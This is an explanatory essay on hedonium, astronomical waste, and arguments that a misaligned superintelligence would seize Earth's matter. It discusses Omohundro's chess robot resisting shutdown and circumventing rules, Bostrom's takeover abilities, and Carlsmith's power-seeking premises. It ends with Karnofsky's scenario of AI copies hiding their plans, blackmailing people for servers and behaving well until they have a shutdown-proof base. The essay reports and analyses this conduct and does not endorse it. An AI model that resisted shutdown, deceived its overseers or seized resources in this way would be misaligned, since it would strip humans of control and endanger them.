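Spreading intelligence everywhere would be a strange goal if the intelligent minds were miserable. Hedonium, matter arranged to produce pleasure, avoids this problem. *Hedonium*, an entry on EA Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good, credits the word to the researcher Carl Shulman. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman (2012) expressed hedonium's output as pleasure per unit of energy and called its painful counterpart dolorium.

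Shulman was asking what the future would be worth to a hedonistic utilitarian, who judges outcomes by adding up pleasure and subtracting pain. Animals produce both very inefficiently compared with hardware built for the purpose. If a civilisation spread across the galaxy and devoted a noticeable share of its resources to either material, all human and animal life would be negligible in the total, which would be roughly

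$$V \approx H E_{+} - D E_{-}.$$

Here $E_{+}$ and $E_{-}$ are the energy spent on hedonium and dolorium, $H$ is the pleasure per joule of hedonium and $D$ is the pain per joule of dolorium. Shulman's default guess was that $H = D$. Evolution can explain why people may find the pain of a deadly injury stronger than the pleasure of sex, since an animal loses far more offspring by dying than it gains by mating once. A designer of hedonium would face no such pressure. If the guess is right, the future is good on balance as long as more energy goes into hedonium than into dolorium, and Shulman thought that even quite weak benevolence could be enough for that.

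Gwern, a commenter, doubted the symmetry because horrific pain is easy to cause and intense pleasure is hard to cause. Shulman answered that this is a feature of evolved nervous systems, which artificial minds need not copy. Knutsson noted that even if finished hedonium and dolorium were equally efficient, the hardware for pain might be cheaper or easier to make. Another commenter, Hedonic Treader, argued that if a powerful faction wants hedonium, its rivals can extort resources from it by threatening to make dolorium.

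Hedonic Treader also expected unregulated expansion to produce little of either, since minds that spend their resources on reproducing would outcompete minds that spend them on bliss. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes Moravec's competitive cyberspace will lead to a happy future, because a civilisation that wanted a lot of hedonium would first have to end the competition.

The philosopher David Pearce has written at length about utilitronium but does not want a universe made of it. In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, Pearce (2019) argues that classical utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise pleasure minus pain, seems to require converting all accessible matter, including people and animals, into utilitronium. Self-copying probes would spread the conversion at close to the speed of light, in what he calls a utilitronium shockwave. Classical utilitarians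 can't dismiss this as a problem for the distant future, because on their view pleasure counts the same whenever it occurs.

Pearce is a negative utilitarian, so his goal is to end suffering. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce and Joy, 2025), an interview thirty years after his book of that name, he says an advantage of his position is that it would not oblige a superintelligence to destroy a blissful civilisation to make utilitronium. He would rather redesign living things so that their experience varies between good and wonderful. He wants the variation because a mind that feels the same bliss whatever happens has lost the signals that intelligence depends on.

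For those who still want utilitronium, Pearce suggests a compromise in which the shockwave starts outside the biosphere and leaves a small region of ordinary, though much happier, minds. He thinks most people would not mind if someone converted a rock on the far side of the Moon. This deals with the most obvious objection to hedonium, that almost nobody wants to become it, and the utilitarian gives up very little because Earth has only about three millionths of the solar system's mass.

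Pearce also rejects the premise that minds can run on digital computers. His argument rests on the binding problem, the question of how activity in billions of separate brain cells adds up to one unified experience. He thinks only quantum effects in the brain can explain it, and that a digital computer, whose parts work as separate bits, could never have a unified experience, however intelligent it became. He admits that few people share this view and says that experiments looking for quantum interference in the nervous system could settle the question. If he is right, Moravec's $10^{30}$ cities would contain no minds, and hedonium could not be digital computronium.

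### What a century of delay costs

Nick Bostrom turned the general feeling that empty stars are a waste into a number. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, considered the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and multiplied three rough estimates. It has about $10^{13}$ stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform $10^{42}$ operations per second, a figure he took from Robert Bradbury's work on Matrioshka brains. A human brain performs about $10^{17}$ operations per second, or fewer. Together these give

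$$\frac{10^{13} \times 10^{42}}{10^{17}} = 10^{38}$$

simulated people living at the same time. If each life lasts a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster costs $10^{38}$ lives. A century has about $3.2 \times 10^9$ seconds, so the loss per second is about $3 \times 10^{28}$ lives, which Bostrom gives as roughly $10^{29}$.

Bostrom's arithmetic is right, and his physical assumptions are cautious. The Sun's output could power more than 100,000 room-temperature bit erasures for each of Bradbury's $10^{42}$ operations, so the estimate doesn't need reversible computing, or hardware anywhere near Landauer's limit. His figures give $10^{25}$ people per star, far fewer than the $10^{36}$ per solar system in Moravec's cities, because he counted how many people a star could run rather than how many its system's atoms could store.

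For readers who doubt that a simulation can be a person, Bostrom repeated the calculation with biological humans. If each star supported ten billion of them, the supercluster would hold $10^{23}$ people, and each second of delay would still mean the loss of more than $10^{13}$ lives. The argument can therefore hold without computronium, though the estimate is smaller by a factor of $10^{15}$.

The argument also depends on assumptions about value. The lives have to be worth living, which Bostrom thought likely for any civilisation able to settle a supercluster. The value of a life must not shrink much because it comes late or because many others are equally happy. The argument still holds if what matters is friendship, noble character or beauty rather than pleasure, provided that more of these things is better.

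At this point the paper seems to be heading for the conclusion that nothing is more urgent than faster technology. Bringing settlement forward by one second would add $10^{29}$ lives, and few charities could compete with that. Bostrom drew a different lesson. Suppose that the resources last for a time $T$, that settlement starts after a delay $t$, and that humanity survives to begin it with probability $P$. If value builds up at a steady rate, the expected total is proportional to

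$$P\left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right).$$

Galaxies last for billions of years. Even if $T$ is only one billion years, a delay of ten million years reduces the total by one per cent, and raising $P$ by one percentage point adds at least as much. This is why Bostrom could say that reducing the risk of extinction, or of some other permanent ruin, by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

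By this formula, starting settlement a year earlier gains about a billionth of the future's value. A project that brings settlement forward by a year but adds a one-in-a-million chance of extinction therefore loses about a thousand times as much as it gains. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should make reducing such risks their first, second, third and fourth priorities.

The same calculation can be a reason to hurry for someone who thinks that speed has no effect on the risk, or that slowness adds to it. In that case each second saved is a pure gain. But they would have to be extremely sure about the risk, because the harm from even a tiny error would outweigh the benefit of avoiding any delay that people could plausibly avoid.

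A person-affecting view of ethics gives a better argument for speed. On this view, only the welfare of people who exist or will exist anyway matters, and it is no loss if a possible person never comes into being. Most of the $10^{38}$ lives then no longer count. Bostrom reasoned that if nobody alive today would survive to enjoy the stars, sudden extinction would deprive each person of about 40 years of life on average. That would be a terrible disaster, but one comparable in scale to poverty and disease.

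Bostrom thought it rash, though, to put the chance of some living people surviving that long below about one per cent. Advanced technology might halt ageing, and those who reached it could have billions of years of greatly expanded experience. Every year of delay is dangerous for people alive today, since some 60 million people die each year. A person-affecting utilitarian must therefore weigh the risk of dying before the technology arrives against the risk of everyone dying because it was developed carelessly. The $10^{38}$ figure doesn't settle this, because the answer depends on how likely each outcome is.

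Later writers have mostly kept Bostrom's conclusion but changed what they mean by "astronomical waste". According to *Astronomical waste*, an encyclopedia entry on the term, people typically use it to mean the cost of never expanding, or of expanding badly, rather than the cost of starting late. People also disagree about whether numbers this large should set anyone's priorities today.

### A million satellites and a "sentient sun"

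On 2 February 2026, Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, announced that it had bought his AI company, xAI. Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*, quotes the announcement, in which Musk describes their mission as "scaling to make a sentient sun to understand the Universe" and carrying the light of consciousness to the stars.

Three days earlier, SpaceX had asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, for permission to launch up to a million of them as orbital data centres. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the company describing the system as a "first step" towards a Kardashev II civilisation, one able to use the entire output of its star. The FCC approved the plan on 25 November 2026. According to Inquisitr's *FCC authorizes SpaceX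 to deploy up to 1 million AI satellites* (2026), the licence requires all one million to be in orbit by 2040. Aviation Week's *FCC Greenlights SpaceX Plan For Orbital Data Centers* (2026) says the first must fly by 2033.

SpaceX's *Starmind*, the project's web page, lists an average computing load of 120 kilowatts per satellite. A million satellites would use 120 gigawatts, about a quarter of the average electricity consumption of the United States. As a share of the Sun's output, this is

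$$\frac{1.2 \times 10^{11}}{3.8 \times 10^{26}} \approx 3 \times 10^{-16},$$

or 3 parts in ten thousand trillion. At SpaceX's figure of 70 kilowatts per ton, the whole constellation would weigh about two million tons, which by coincidence is also about 3 parts in $10^{16}$ of Earth's mass.

Chips as efficient as NVIDIA's Rubin would perform about $2.4 \times 10^{24}$ four-bit operations per second on 120 gigawatts. If each of these counted as one of Bostrom's operations, which is a generous assumption, the satellites would match about 24 million human brains. His estimate for a single star was $10^{25}$ brains.

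Launches from Earth could never close that gap. Telecompetitor's *SpaceX acquires xAI as Musk eyes space-based data centers* reports that Musk envisions adding 100 gigawatts of computing a year and eventually a terawatt a year. At a terawatt a year, matching the Sun's output would take 380 trillion years. SatNow's *SpaceX Officially Announced the Acquisition of Elon Musk's Startup xAI* quotes a smaller benchmark from the same announcement, a millionth of the Sun's energy, which would still take 380 million years. A sentient sun would need factories in space that build more factories, so that capacity doubles repeatedly. Starting from 120 gigawatts, capacity would reach the Sun's full output after just under 52 doublings. In the announcement, Musk looks forward to "self-growing bases on the Moon", but the FCC has licensed only the satellites.

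The satellites can be justified without the cosmic goal. On its page, SpaceX advertises cheap AI computing "for Earth" and presents orbit as a way around the difficulty of finding enough electricity on the ground. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three other leading developers, mostly defend building more capable AI by pointing to better medicine, faster science and economic growth. None of these benefits requires dismantling a planet, and people alive now could enjoy them all.

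The usual case for building superintelligence would still hold if everyone agreed to leave the stars alone. The cosmic case adds much less support for rapid development than one might expect from its numbers, because anyone who adopts Bostrom's premises in order to count the $10^{38}$ lives also has to accept that a small increase in risk outweighs a large gain in speed. A better argument for moving quickly is that patients will die before a cure arrives.

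### Whether to take the Sun apart

Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, argues in *On Eating the Sun* (2025) that within 10,000 years machines will probably have turned at least half of the Sun's mass-energy into computers, supporting equipment and fuel. This prediction doesn't depend on anyone approving of the outcome. The Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years. Lloyd's speed limit rises with a computer's mass-energy, and a reversible computer can run without using up much of that energy, so Taylor concludes that a mature civilisation would value the Sun more as raw material than as a source of power.

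Taylor then considers who might be in charge when technology is advancing very fast. If there are rival agents, whoever has more machines has an advantage, so each has a strong incentive to take as much of the Sun as possible. If one coordinated power is in control, it will still want to discover technology quickly, partly because of astronomical waste. It might be wary of decisions that are hard to reverse, but she thinks it would go ahead because it could rebuild the machines into something else later.

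The physical part of this argument holds only for hardware that erases very little information. Computers like today's would run short of power before matter, so the Sun would be more useful to them left burning inside a swarm of collectors. One reader of the post asked why the Sun wasn't already in its most useful form, since the builders would want to fuse some of the hydrogen anyway.

Several readers also objected to the claim that the Sun could be removed in 10,000 years. One said that the post depended mainly on this claim and that Taylor had barely argued for it. Another pointed to the energy needed, about 20 million years of the Sun's output, although the heat already inside the Sun would supply about half. To finish in 10,000 years, the builders would have to use energy at least a thousand times as fast as the Sun emits it. Fusing less than a thousandth of the Sun's hydrogen would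 release enough energy, but getting rid of the waste heat at that rate is much harder, and Taylor doesn't say how anyone would do it. One defender answered that a superintelligence would have the technology to figure something out. Perhaps it would, but even if that suggests the Sun could be removed eventually, it is a weak reason to pick 10,000 years.

Taylor's post doesn't say whether taking the Sun apart would be good. Her readers discussed that question, and one was baffled by how casually people talked about it. This reader argued that many people, probably most, would want to keep living on Earth in their own bodies and have children there. Groups that wanted this would also tend to have more descendants than groups that didn't, so the preference was unlikely to die out. Under any vaguely democratic system, no majority would vote to bulldoze the Earth, and the reader doubted that a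 majority would vote to replace the Sun within a few years. If it did happen, the reader thought the most likely cause would be something like a fanatical dictatorship.

Another reader agreed that the prospect was horrifying but thought leaving the Sun alone was horrifying too. The universe is expanding, so galaxies at the edge of what we could reach are always moving out of range. By this reader's estimate, a two-year delay would forfeit 0.00000004 per cent of the reachable universe, or 200 galaxies with 80 trillion stars. The reader asked whether it was worth giving those up so that people like the Amish could have the real Sun instead of an indistinguishable copy. The two figures are consistent only if about 500 billion galaxies are within reach, more than ten times the usual estimates, so the loss is probably closer to ten galaxies than to 200, though that is still an enormous number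 of stars.

An artificial Sun is less far-fetched than it sounds. One reader estimated that imitating the Sun for people on Earth would take less than a billionth of its light, which is correct, since Earth intercepts only about half a billionth. People might not accept the imitation, however. One defender of the idea compared their likely opposition to past resistance to cars and dense housing, and argued that a good government should sometimes overrule such resistance. The comparison is strained because people who disliked cars did not stand to lose the Sun.

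Critics of the galaxy argument asked in what sense anyone was throwing away galaxies that would take billions of years to reach. They also argued, more practically, that keeping the Sun need not delay expansion much. A civilisation could build its industry at Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, or from a tenth of one per cent of the Sun, without affecting life on Earth. That fraction of the Sun has about the mass of Jupiter, or more than 300 Earths, which should be ample for sending probes to other galaxies. Another reader suggested removing two-thirds of the Sun's mass, because the small, dim star left over would burn for trillions of years. Mirrors or a closer orbit would keep Earth warm.

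## The case that a misaligned superintelligence would take all the matter

Taylor's readers were discussing what people would choose to do with the Sun. Some AI safety researchers think people may never get to choose, because a misaligned superintelligence would take the matter for purposes of its own. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The system has goals that reach over the wider world and don't end with a limited task.
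2. More matter and energy would help it achieve almost any such goal.
3. It can overpower anyone who opposes it.
4. Nothing in its goals protects people.
5. It therefore puts Earth's matter and energy to other uses, and people die as a side effect.

An AI might use a planet's matter to build computers, but it might also build power plants, factories or spacecraft.

The most influential version of the argument is in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom concludes, fairly cautiously, that human extinction is "a plausible default outcome" of explosive growth in machine intelligence, according to *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's reasoning hosted by the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Others who use the same premises are much more confident of that outcome.

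### Why almost any goal calls for resources

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early and detailed defence of the idea that very different goals lead to the same behaviour. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that an AI system with harmless goals can still cause harm. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a short lecture on the paper, illustrates this with a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

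Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, however its engineers built it. He says a capable enough chess robot would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". It can't win games once someone switches it off, so it will try to prevent that. Better algorithms would help it in every future game, so it will try to improve itself. It will also try to keep its goal from changing, because a later version with a different goal would stop playing chess. It will try to acquire space, time, free energy and matter, which help with almost any goal, and it has no particular reason to care who gets hurt.

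Forbidding particular actions might not help much. Omohundro expects that if the designers stopped the robot from altering its own code, it would look for a way around the rule, perhaps by building another machine to do the forbidden work.

He also explains why a machine would pursue a goal so consistently. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, paying for every trip. Rivals can exploit such inconsistencies, so a system able to redesign itself has a reason to remove them. According to a theorem in economics, an agent without them acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, which gives each outcome a numerical score.

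But the theorem allows the score to measure anything, so a machine with a consistent preference for sitting still would satisfy it. Omohundro's reasoning shows what a capable agent would do if it had a far-reaching goal. Whether a real system would have such a goal depends on how people build and train it.

A machine that cheated by changing its own score might still seek more matter. Omohundro notes that if the robot's goal is to raise the number in its "games won" register, it can change the number without playing. Each extra bit of memory doubles the largest number a register can hold, so a machine whose goal was to make the number as large as possible would have a use for all the memory it could build.

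Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is a more careful version of Omohundro's idea. Bostrom claims only that many intelligent agents would probably pursue the same means across a wide range of final goals and situations. The philosopher John Danaher explains in a post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that this makes a superintelligence slightly easier to predict, even for someone who doesn't know its final goals. Bostrom combines this with the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If he is right, a system would not come to care about people just by becoming more intelligent. Not everyone accepts the convergence thesis, and Gallow uses decision theory to test it in *Instrumental Convergence?*.

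A system that wants resources is harmless if it can't get them. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of the sixth chapter of Bostrom's book, he lists six abilities that would matter most to an AI trying to take control: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. A system good enough at improving its own intelligence could give itself the other five. Bostrom measures these abilities against those of other agents nearby, so the premise that an AI could get the resources it wants is strongest if one system gets far ahead of everyone else, including other AI systems.

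### The premise that carries the most weight

In a 2008 book chapter on AI and global risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are made of "atoms which it can use for something else". Taken literally, this is a weak reason to kill anyone, because all the human bodies on Earth make up less than one part in ten trillion of the planet's mass. The line works better as a description of indifference. An AI could kill people to get the matter around them, just as a builder who wants the ground under an anthill could kill the ants without having any use for them.

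Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, defends this reasoning in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He considers an AI that is completely indifferent to people and asks why it wouldn't leave Earth alone and mine asteroids instead. One answer is that it could mine both. It would harvest the biosphere as long as this yielded more energy than it used, however much energy was available elsewhere. Another is that people would die even if the AI never touched them, because Earth would freeze once the AI surrounded the Sun with collectors or took it apart. Soares also thinks people would be a nuisance to the AI, since they might build a second superintelligence.

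Soares said from memory that burning a square metre of biosphere gives about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. For land this is about right. But all the living matter on Earth would release only about $2 \times 10^{22}$ joules if burned, about as much as the Sun emits in 50 microseconds. An agent would therefore find this fuel worth collecting only if it saw no reason at all to leave it in place.

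His comparison with farm animals leads to the same point. People keep cows partly because they can't yet turn a cow's parts into anything more useful. The number of horses fell sharply after the invention of the car, and people keep many of the remaining horses because they like them. By analogy, people would survive an AI that had no use for them only if it cared about them.

When readers objected, Soares agreed that his post was not enough to show that we will probably all die. He had meant it to show what follows if an AI is indifferent, and he called the claim that AI is unlikely to care about us at all "a key further piece of argument". That makes the fourth premise the most important. A system could have vast ambitions, seek more resources and be able to defeat everyone, and still leave people alive because some part of its goals protected them. The argument therefore requires developers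 not just to miss the exact goals they intended, but to fail so completely that nothing in the system's goals gives it a reason to spare people. People disagree about how much an AI would have to give up to spare them, and how much it would have to care.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for this premise in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Training rewards good behaviour, which many different goals could produce. They compare training to evolution, which rewarded our ancestors for eating energy-rich food and produced people who enjoy sweeteners with no energy in them. Similarly, an AI trained to be helpful might come to want something that only resembled helpfulness in training. Once it had the power to get what it wanted, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the best way to do so involved keeping people healthy and free.

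The comparison with evolution is a good reason to expect goals that differ from the intended ones. It is a weaker reason to expect goals that include no concern for people, because humans still have many of the tastes that evolution rewarded, such as a liking for fruit, even though we also like artificial sweeteners.

### Paperclips and proofs

Two thought experiments have made the argument famous, and in each of them the AI wants matter for a different reason.

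Bostrom devised the paperclip maximiser in the early 2000s. As *The Misfit Prodigy*, a book chapter about him, describes it, someone gives a powerful AI the task of improving a paperclip factory's output, and the AI is able to improve itself to do so. In a review of *Superintelligence* on the website Fourmilab, the AI goes on to dismantle Earth and the other planets and send out self-reproducing probes, until it has turned the visible universe into paperclips.

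If the AI's final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, it values matter in one particular form. A paperclip weighs about a gram, so each extra kilogram of steel makes about a thousand more paperclips, and the last kilogram in the galaxy is worth as much to the AI as the first. The AI would need computers to plan and to run its mines, but it would build only as many as the work required, and at the end it would do best to turn them into paperclips too.

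The other thought experiment is the Riemann hypothesis catastrophe, which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, credits to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. The Riemann hypothesis is an unproven conjecture from 1859 which implies that the prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as they could be. In Minsky's version, a machine told to settle whether the hypothesis is true takes over Earth's resources to build supercomputers, and in Bostrom's book it converts the whole solar system into computers.

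The Riemann machine's only goal is to answer a yes-or-no question, and the answer would fit in one bit of memory. Computronium is only a means of getting that answer, and the machine would have no further use for it once it was sure.

Bostrom calls this kind of disaster infrastructure profusion. EA Forum's *Malignant AI failure mode* describes it as turning large parts of the accessible universe into infrastructure for some goal, and so preventing humanity from realising its long-term potential. Bostrom distinguishes this from perverse instantiation, in which an AI satisfies the literal wording of its goal in a way its programmers didn't intend. The paperclip story can involve both, since nobody wanted that many paperclips or factories. In the Riemann story, the programmers get the answer they asked for, and all the harm comes from the equipment used to find it.

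### Why a modest goal may not help

The obvious remedy is to give the AI a limited goal. An AI told to make exactly a million paperclips, or to settle one question, seems to have a natural stopping point.

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that an AI built to make a set number of paperclips might not stop once it had made them. A careful reasoner never assigns zero probability to having made a mistake. It may have miscounted the paperclips, or its sensors or memory may be faulty. If it values only having succeeded, it will always prefer to be slightly more certain. It can become more certain by counting again, building better instruments, and building more computers to work out how it might be wrong.

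A simple model shows how this works. Suppose the AI starts with a probability $q$ that its answer is wrong, and each independent check misses an error with probability $\varepsilon$. If $q$ is small, then after $n$ checks that find nothing, the remaining doubt is roughly

$$q\,\varepsilon^n.$$

If $q$ is one in a hundred and $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand, four checks reduce the doubt to one in a hundred trillion. A sensible person would stop long before then, because they would rather spend the time and money on something else. But $q\,\varepsilon^n$ never reaches zero, so an AI with nothing else to spend its resources on always gains a little from another check. In practice its doubt would also shrink more slowly, because all the checks might share a flaw, such as a mistake in the AI's own reasoning.

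In the same model, the AI would stop after the fourth check if it valued leaving Earth alone even a trillionth as much as being right. The gain from more checking soon becomes so small that almost any competing concern outweighs it. So a modest goal leads to the destruction of Earth only if the system has no other concern, not even a slight dislike of using things up. A paperclip maximiser's gains don't shrink in this way, because each planet yields as many paperclips per kilogram of steel as the one before.

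Telling the AI to stop at 95 per cent certainty is an improvement, but Bostrom points out that it could reach that target either by quietly writing a proof or by seizing the planet before writing one. The instruction doesn't favour the quiet plan, and a system that looks for the plan most likely to work could still choose the drastic one. To prevent this, designers would need to make the system penalise large side effects or limit the resources it may use.

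### The Riemann hypothesis is proved

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model, Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's own note, which is the primary account. Alpöge writes that he steered the work towards a promising combination of ideas, and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The method also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a larger family of functions.

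Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separately written checkers had accepted it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes another full check on university servers, in which a second, independent program checked 1,484,729 definitions and theorems and found no errors.

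Like the machine in the thought experiment, the checkers used computing power to become more certain. They even had formal proofs that two of their programs could never accept a false proof. Those proofs assume the standard foundations of mathematics, so a tiny doubt remained. The checkers published their verdict anyway, because more certainty was not worth the effort.

Alpöge has not said how much computing the proof took. *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), a post on the blog Grey Enlightenment, guesses that it took at least a thousand times as much as the blogger had used on a much smaller problem, which cost $1,300 in AI subscriptions and extra usage. The computing for the proof probably cost far more than any private person could afford, but it was done on existing computers.

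Suppose, generously, that the project had one of NVIDIA's 100-megawatt data centres to itself for the six weeks in which most of the progress came. It would then have performed about $7 \times 10^{27}$ operations. Even if each of these counted as a thousand elementary ones, Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter could do the same work in less than a billionth of a second, so the task didn't need a planet's worth of matter.

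Settling the Riemann hypothesis did not require a machine to take the solar system apart, so one reading of the thought experiment is now wrong. This does not affect the argument about certainty, which concerns what an agent with no stopping point would do after finding the proof. More computing also always helps with some tasks, such as finding as many digits of pi as possible.

The system that proved the hypothesis was in a very different position from the machine in the story, because Alpöge directed it and decided when the work was done. Earlier in 2026, a colleague had asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the problem. Anthropic reported that the model failed, but raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. It did not try to seize more hardware to finish the proof. This is mildly reassuring about present systems, but it is weak evidence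 about a superintelligence, since a system too weak to take over the world has no reason to try.

Some people regard the proof as a warning for another reason. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky calls the Riemann hypothesis the mathematical result people had most clearly named in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. He expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything that can be tested, including improvements to AI itself. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports one reply to such worries, which is that the problem may have been easier than expected. Soares answered that better AI algorithms might then also be easier to find than expected.

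Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, considers the possibility that such ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding. The proof can't settle that, but it arrived much earlier than most people expected. Just before the announcement, the central forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 2035. The proof should therefore lead us to expect that an AI system might be able to overpower its opponents sooner than we had thought, but it isn't evidence about whether such a system would care about them.

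### Whether it has to be computers

People would die long before anyone finished turning Earth into computronium, and heat alone would be enough to kill them. Earth absorbs about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ watts of sunlight and gets rid of the same amount by radiating it into space. If industry adds waste heat equal to a fraction $f$ of that sunlight, the surface warms until it radiates the extra heat as well. Assuming the atmosphere traps heat as it does now, the average temperature rises from $T$, about 288 kelvin, to

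$$T' = T(1+f)^{1/4}.$$

At $f = 0.1$ the average temperature rises by about 7°C. At $f = 1$ it rises by 54°C, to nearly 70°C. Humanity now uses energy at about one six-thousandth of the rate at $f = 1$, so industry would reach that rate after 13 doublings. The warming would be the same whether the heat came from computers, steelworks or rocket factories.

Taking the planet apart would be far worse. Even spread over a thousand years, it would use energy about 50,000 times as fast as Earth absorbs sunlight. If one part in 50,000 of that energy ended up as heat at the surface, the average temperature would reach the same 70°C.

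Collectors around the Sun would be just as deadly if they blocked the light that reaches Earth. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who disagreed with much of Soares's post, thought that climate damage from rapid industrialisation was more important and more plausible than a Dyson sphere. Such industrialisation requires no technology beyond machines that can build more machines. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares also describe power plants and computers multiplying until Earth is too hot to live on.

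The argument that people would die therefore doesn't depend on the matter being turned into computers. Whether the AI would fill the solar system with computronium is harder to predict, because it depends on what the AI wants. Almost any goal requires some computing, but once an agent has a good plan, more computing adds little, and most goals would then require using the matter for something else. An AI that wanted to reach distant galaxies quickly would use its matter for probes and the machinery to launch them. Computronium would take up most of the matter only if the AI wanted computation itself or something that consists of computation, such as simulated minds, an enormous number stored in memory, or ever more checks of a proof.

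## The case that AI is dangerous even if matter is left alone

Many people who worry about AI fear that humans will lose control of AI systems, and have no opinion on what a superintelligence would do with the planets. They think losing control would be a disaster whether the systems took the solar system apart or never left Earth. On this view, matter conversion only illustrates how far a powerful agent might go, and anyone who finds that example far-fetched can ignore it.

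One way to test whether an argument that AI is dangerous depends on computronium is to list its premises and remove any that mention converting matter or the far future. If the remaining premises still support an alarming conclusion, the argument probably does not need computronium. But a remaining premise may depend on matter conversion without mentioning it, so the reasons for believing those premises need checking too.

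### Six premises, one of them about the far future

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out the argument as six premises about the years up to 2070. They concern what he calls APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, engineering or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand fairly accurately what they would gain from power over people. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

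| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them. | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to deploy. | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% |
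| 5. This grows until AI systems have permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity. | 40% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% |

An existential catastrophe, as Carlsmith uses the term, destroys humanity's long-term potential. Only the sixth premise refers to that, and none of the six mentions converting matter. Multiplying all the probabilities gives

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.051,$$

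or about 5 per cent. Without the sixth premise the product is 5.4 per cent, and the conclusion is that AI systems permanently disempower nearly everyone by 2070. The word "permanently" also refers to the future, but someone who cares only about people now alive still has reason to mind losing power for the rest of their life. Carlsmith chose 2070 partly because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

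His figures now look low. Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. AI systems can now do some of the research and planning he had in mind, so the first two premises are much more likely than they seemed in 2021. If both were certain and his other figures stayed the same, the chance of disempowerment would be 10.4 per cent.

Without the sixth premise, the argument may not worry someone like Hans Moravec, who expected robots to replace us and was content with that. He could accept the first five premises without alarm. Carlsmith's answer to people like Moravec is that sharing power with AI systems may be right, but humanity should choose it deliberately instead of having it forced on us by machines we failed to control. That answer doesn't depend on how many stars our descendants might settle.

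The fourth premise rests on instrumental convergence, just as the extinction argument does, but the resources Carlsmith discusses are ordinary. A system might hack into computers, buy or rent computing time, make money, take over automated factories, hire or threaten people, and influence politics. It could do all this even if it had no use for matter beyond Earth. Carlsmith also doubts that such a system would necessarily succeed, since it would face monitoring, rival AI systems, and governments that earlier accidents had frightened into acting.

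### Hundreds of millions of copies

The extinction argument assumes that AI could overpower anyone who opposed it, usually because it is far more intelligent than people. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems no more intelligent than humans could do so if there were enough of them.

Karnofsky imagines an AI system that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do. He assumes that training it takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculates that the computers that trained the system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, reserves included, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies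 could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they had, so there might soon be billions of them.

People could switch off the servers, so Karnofsky thinks the copies would first need a base that was safe from shutdown. They might pay or blackmail people to rent servers for them. They might also appear to work for the company that owned them while using its data centre for their own plans. Until they had a base, they would mostly behave well, much as a discontented population avoids attacking its government until a revolution has a real chance.

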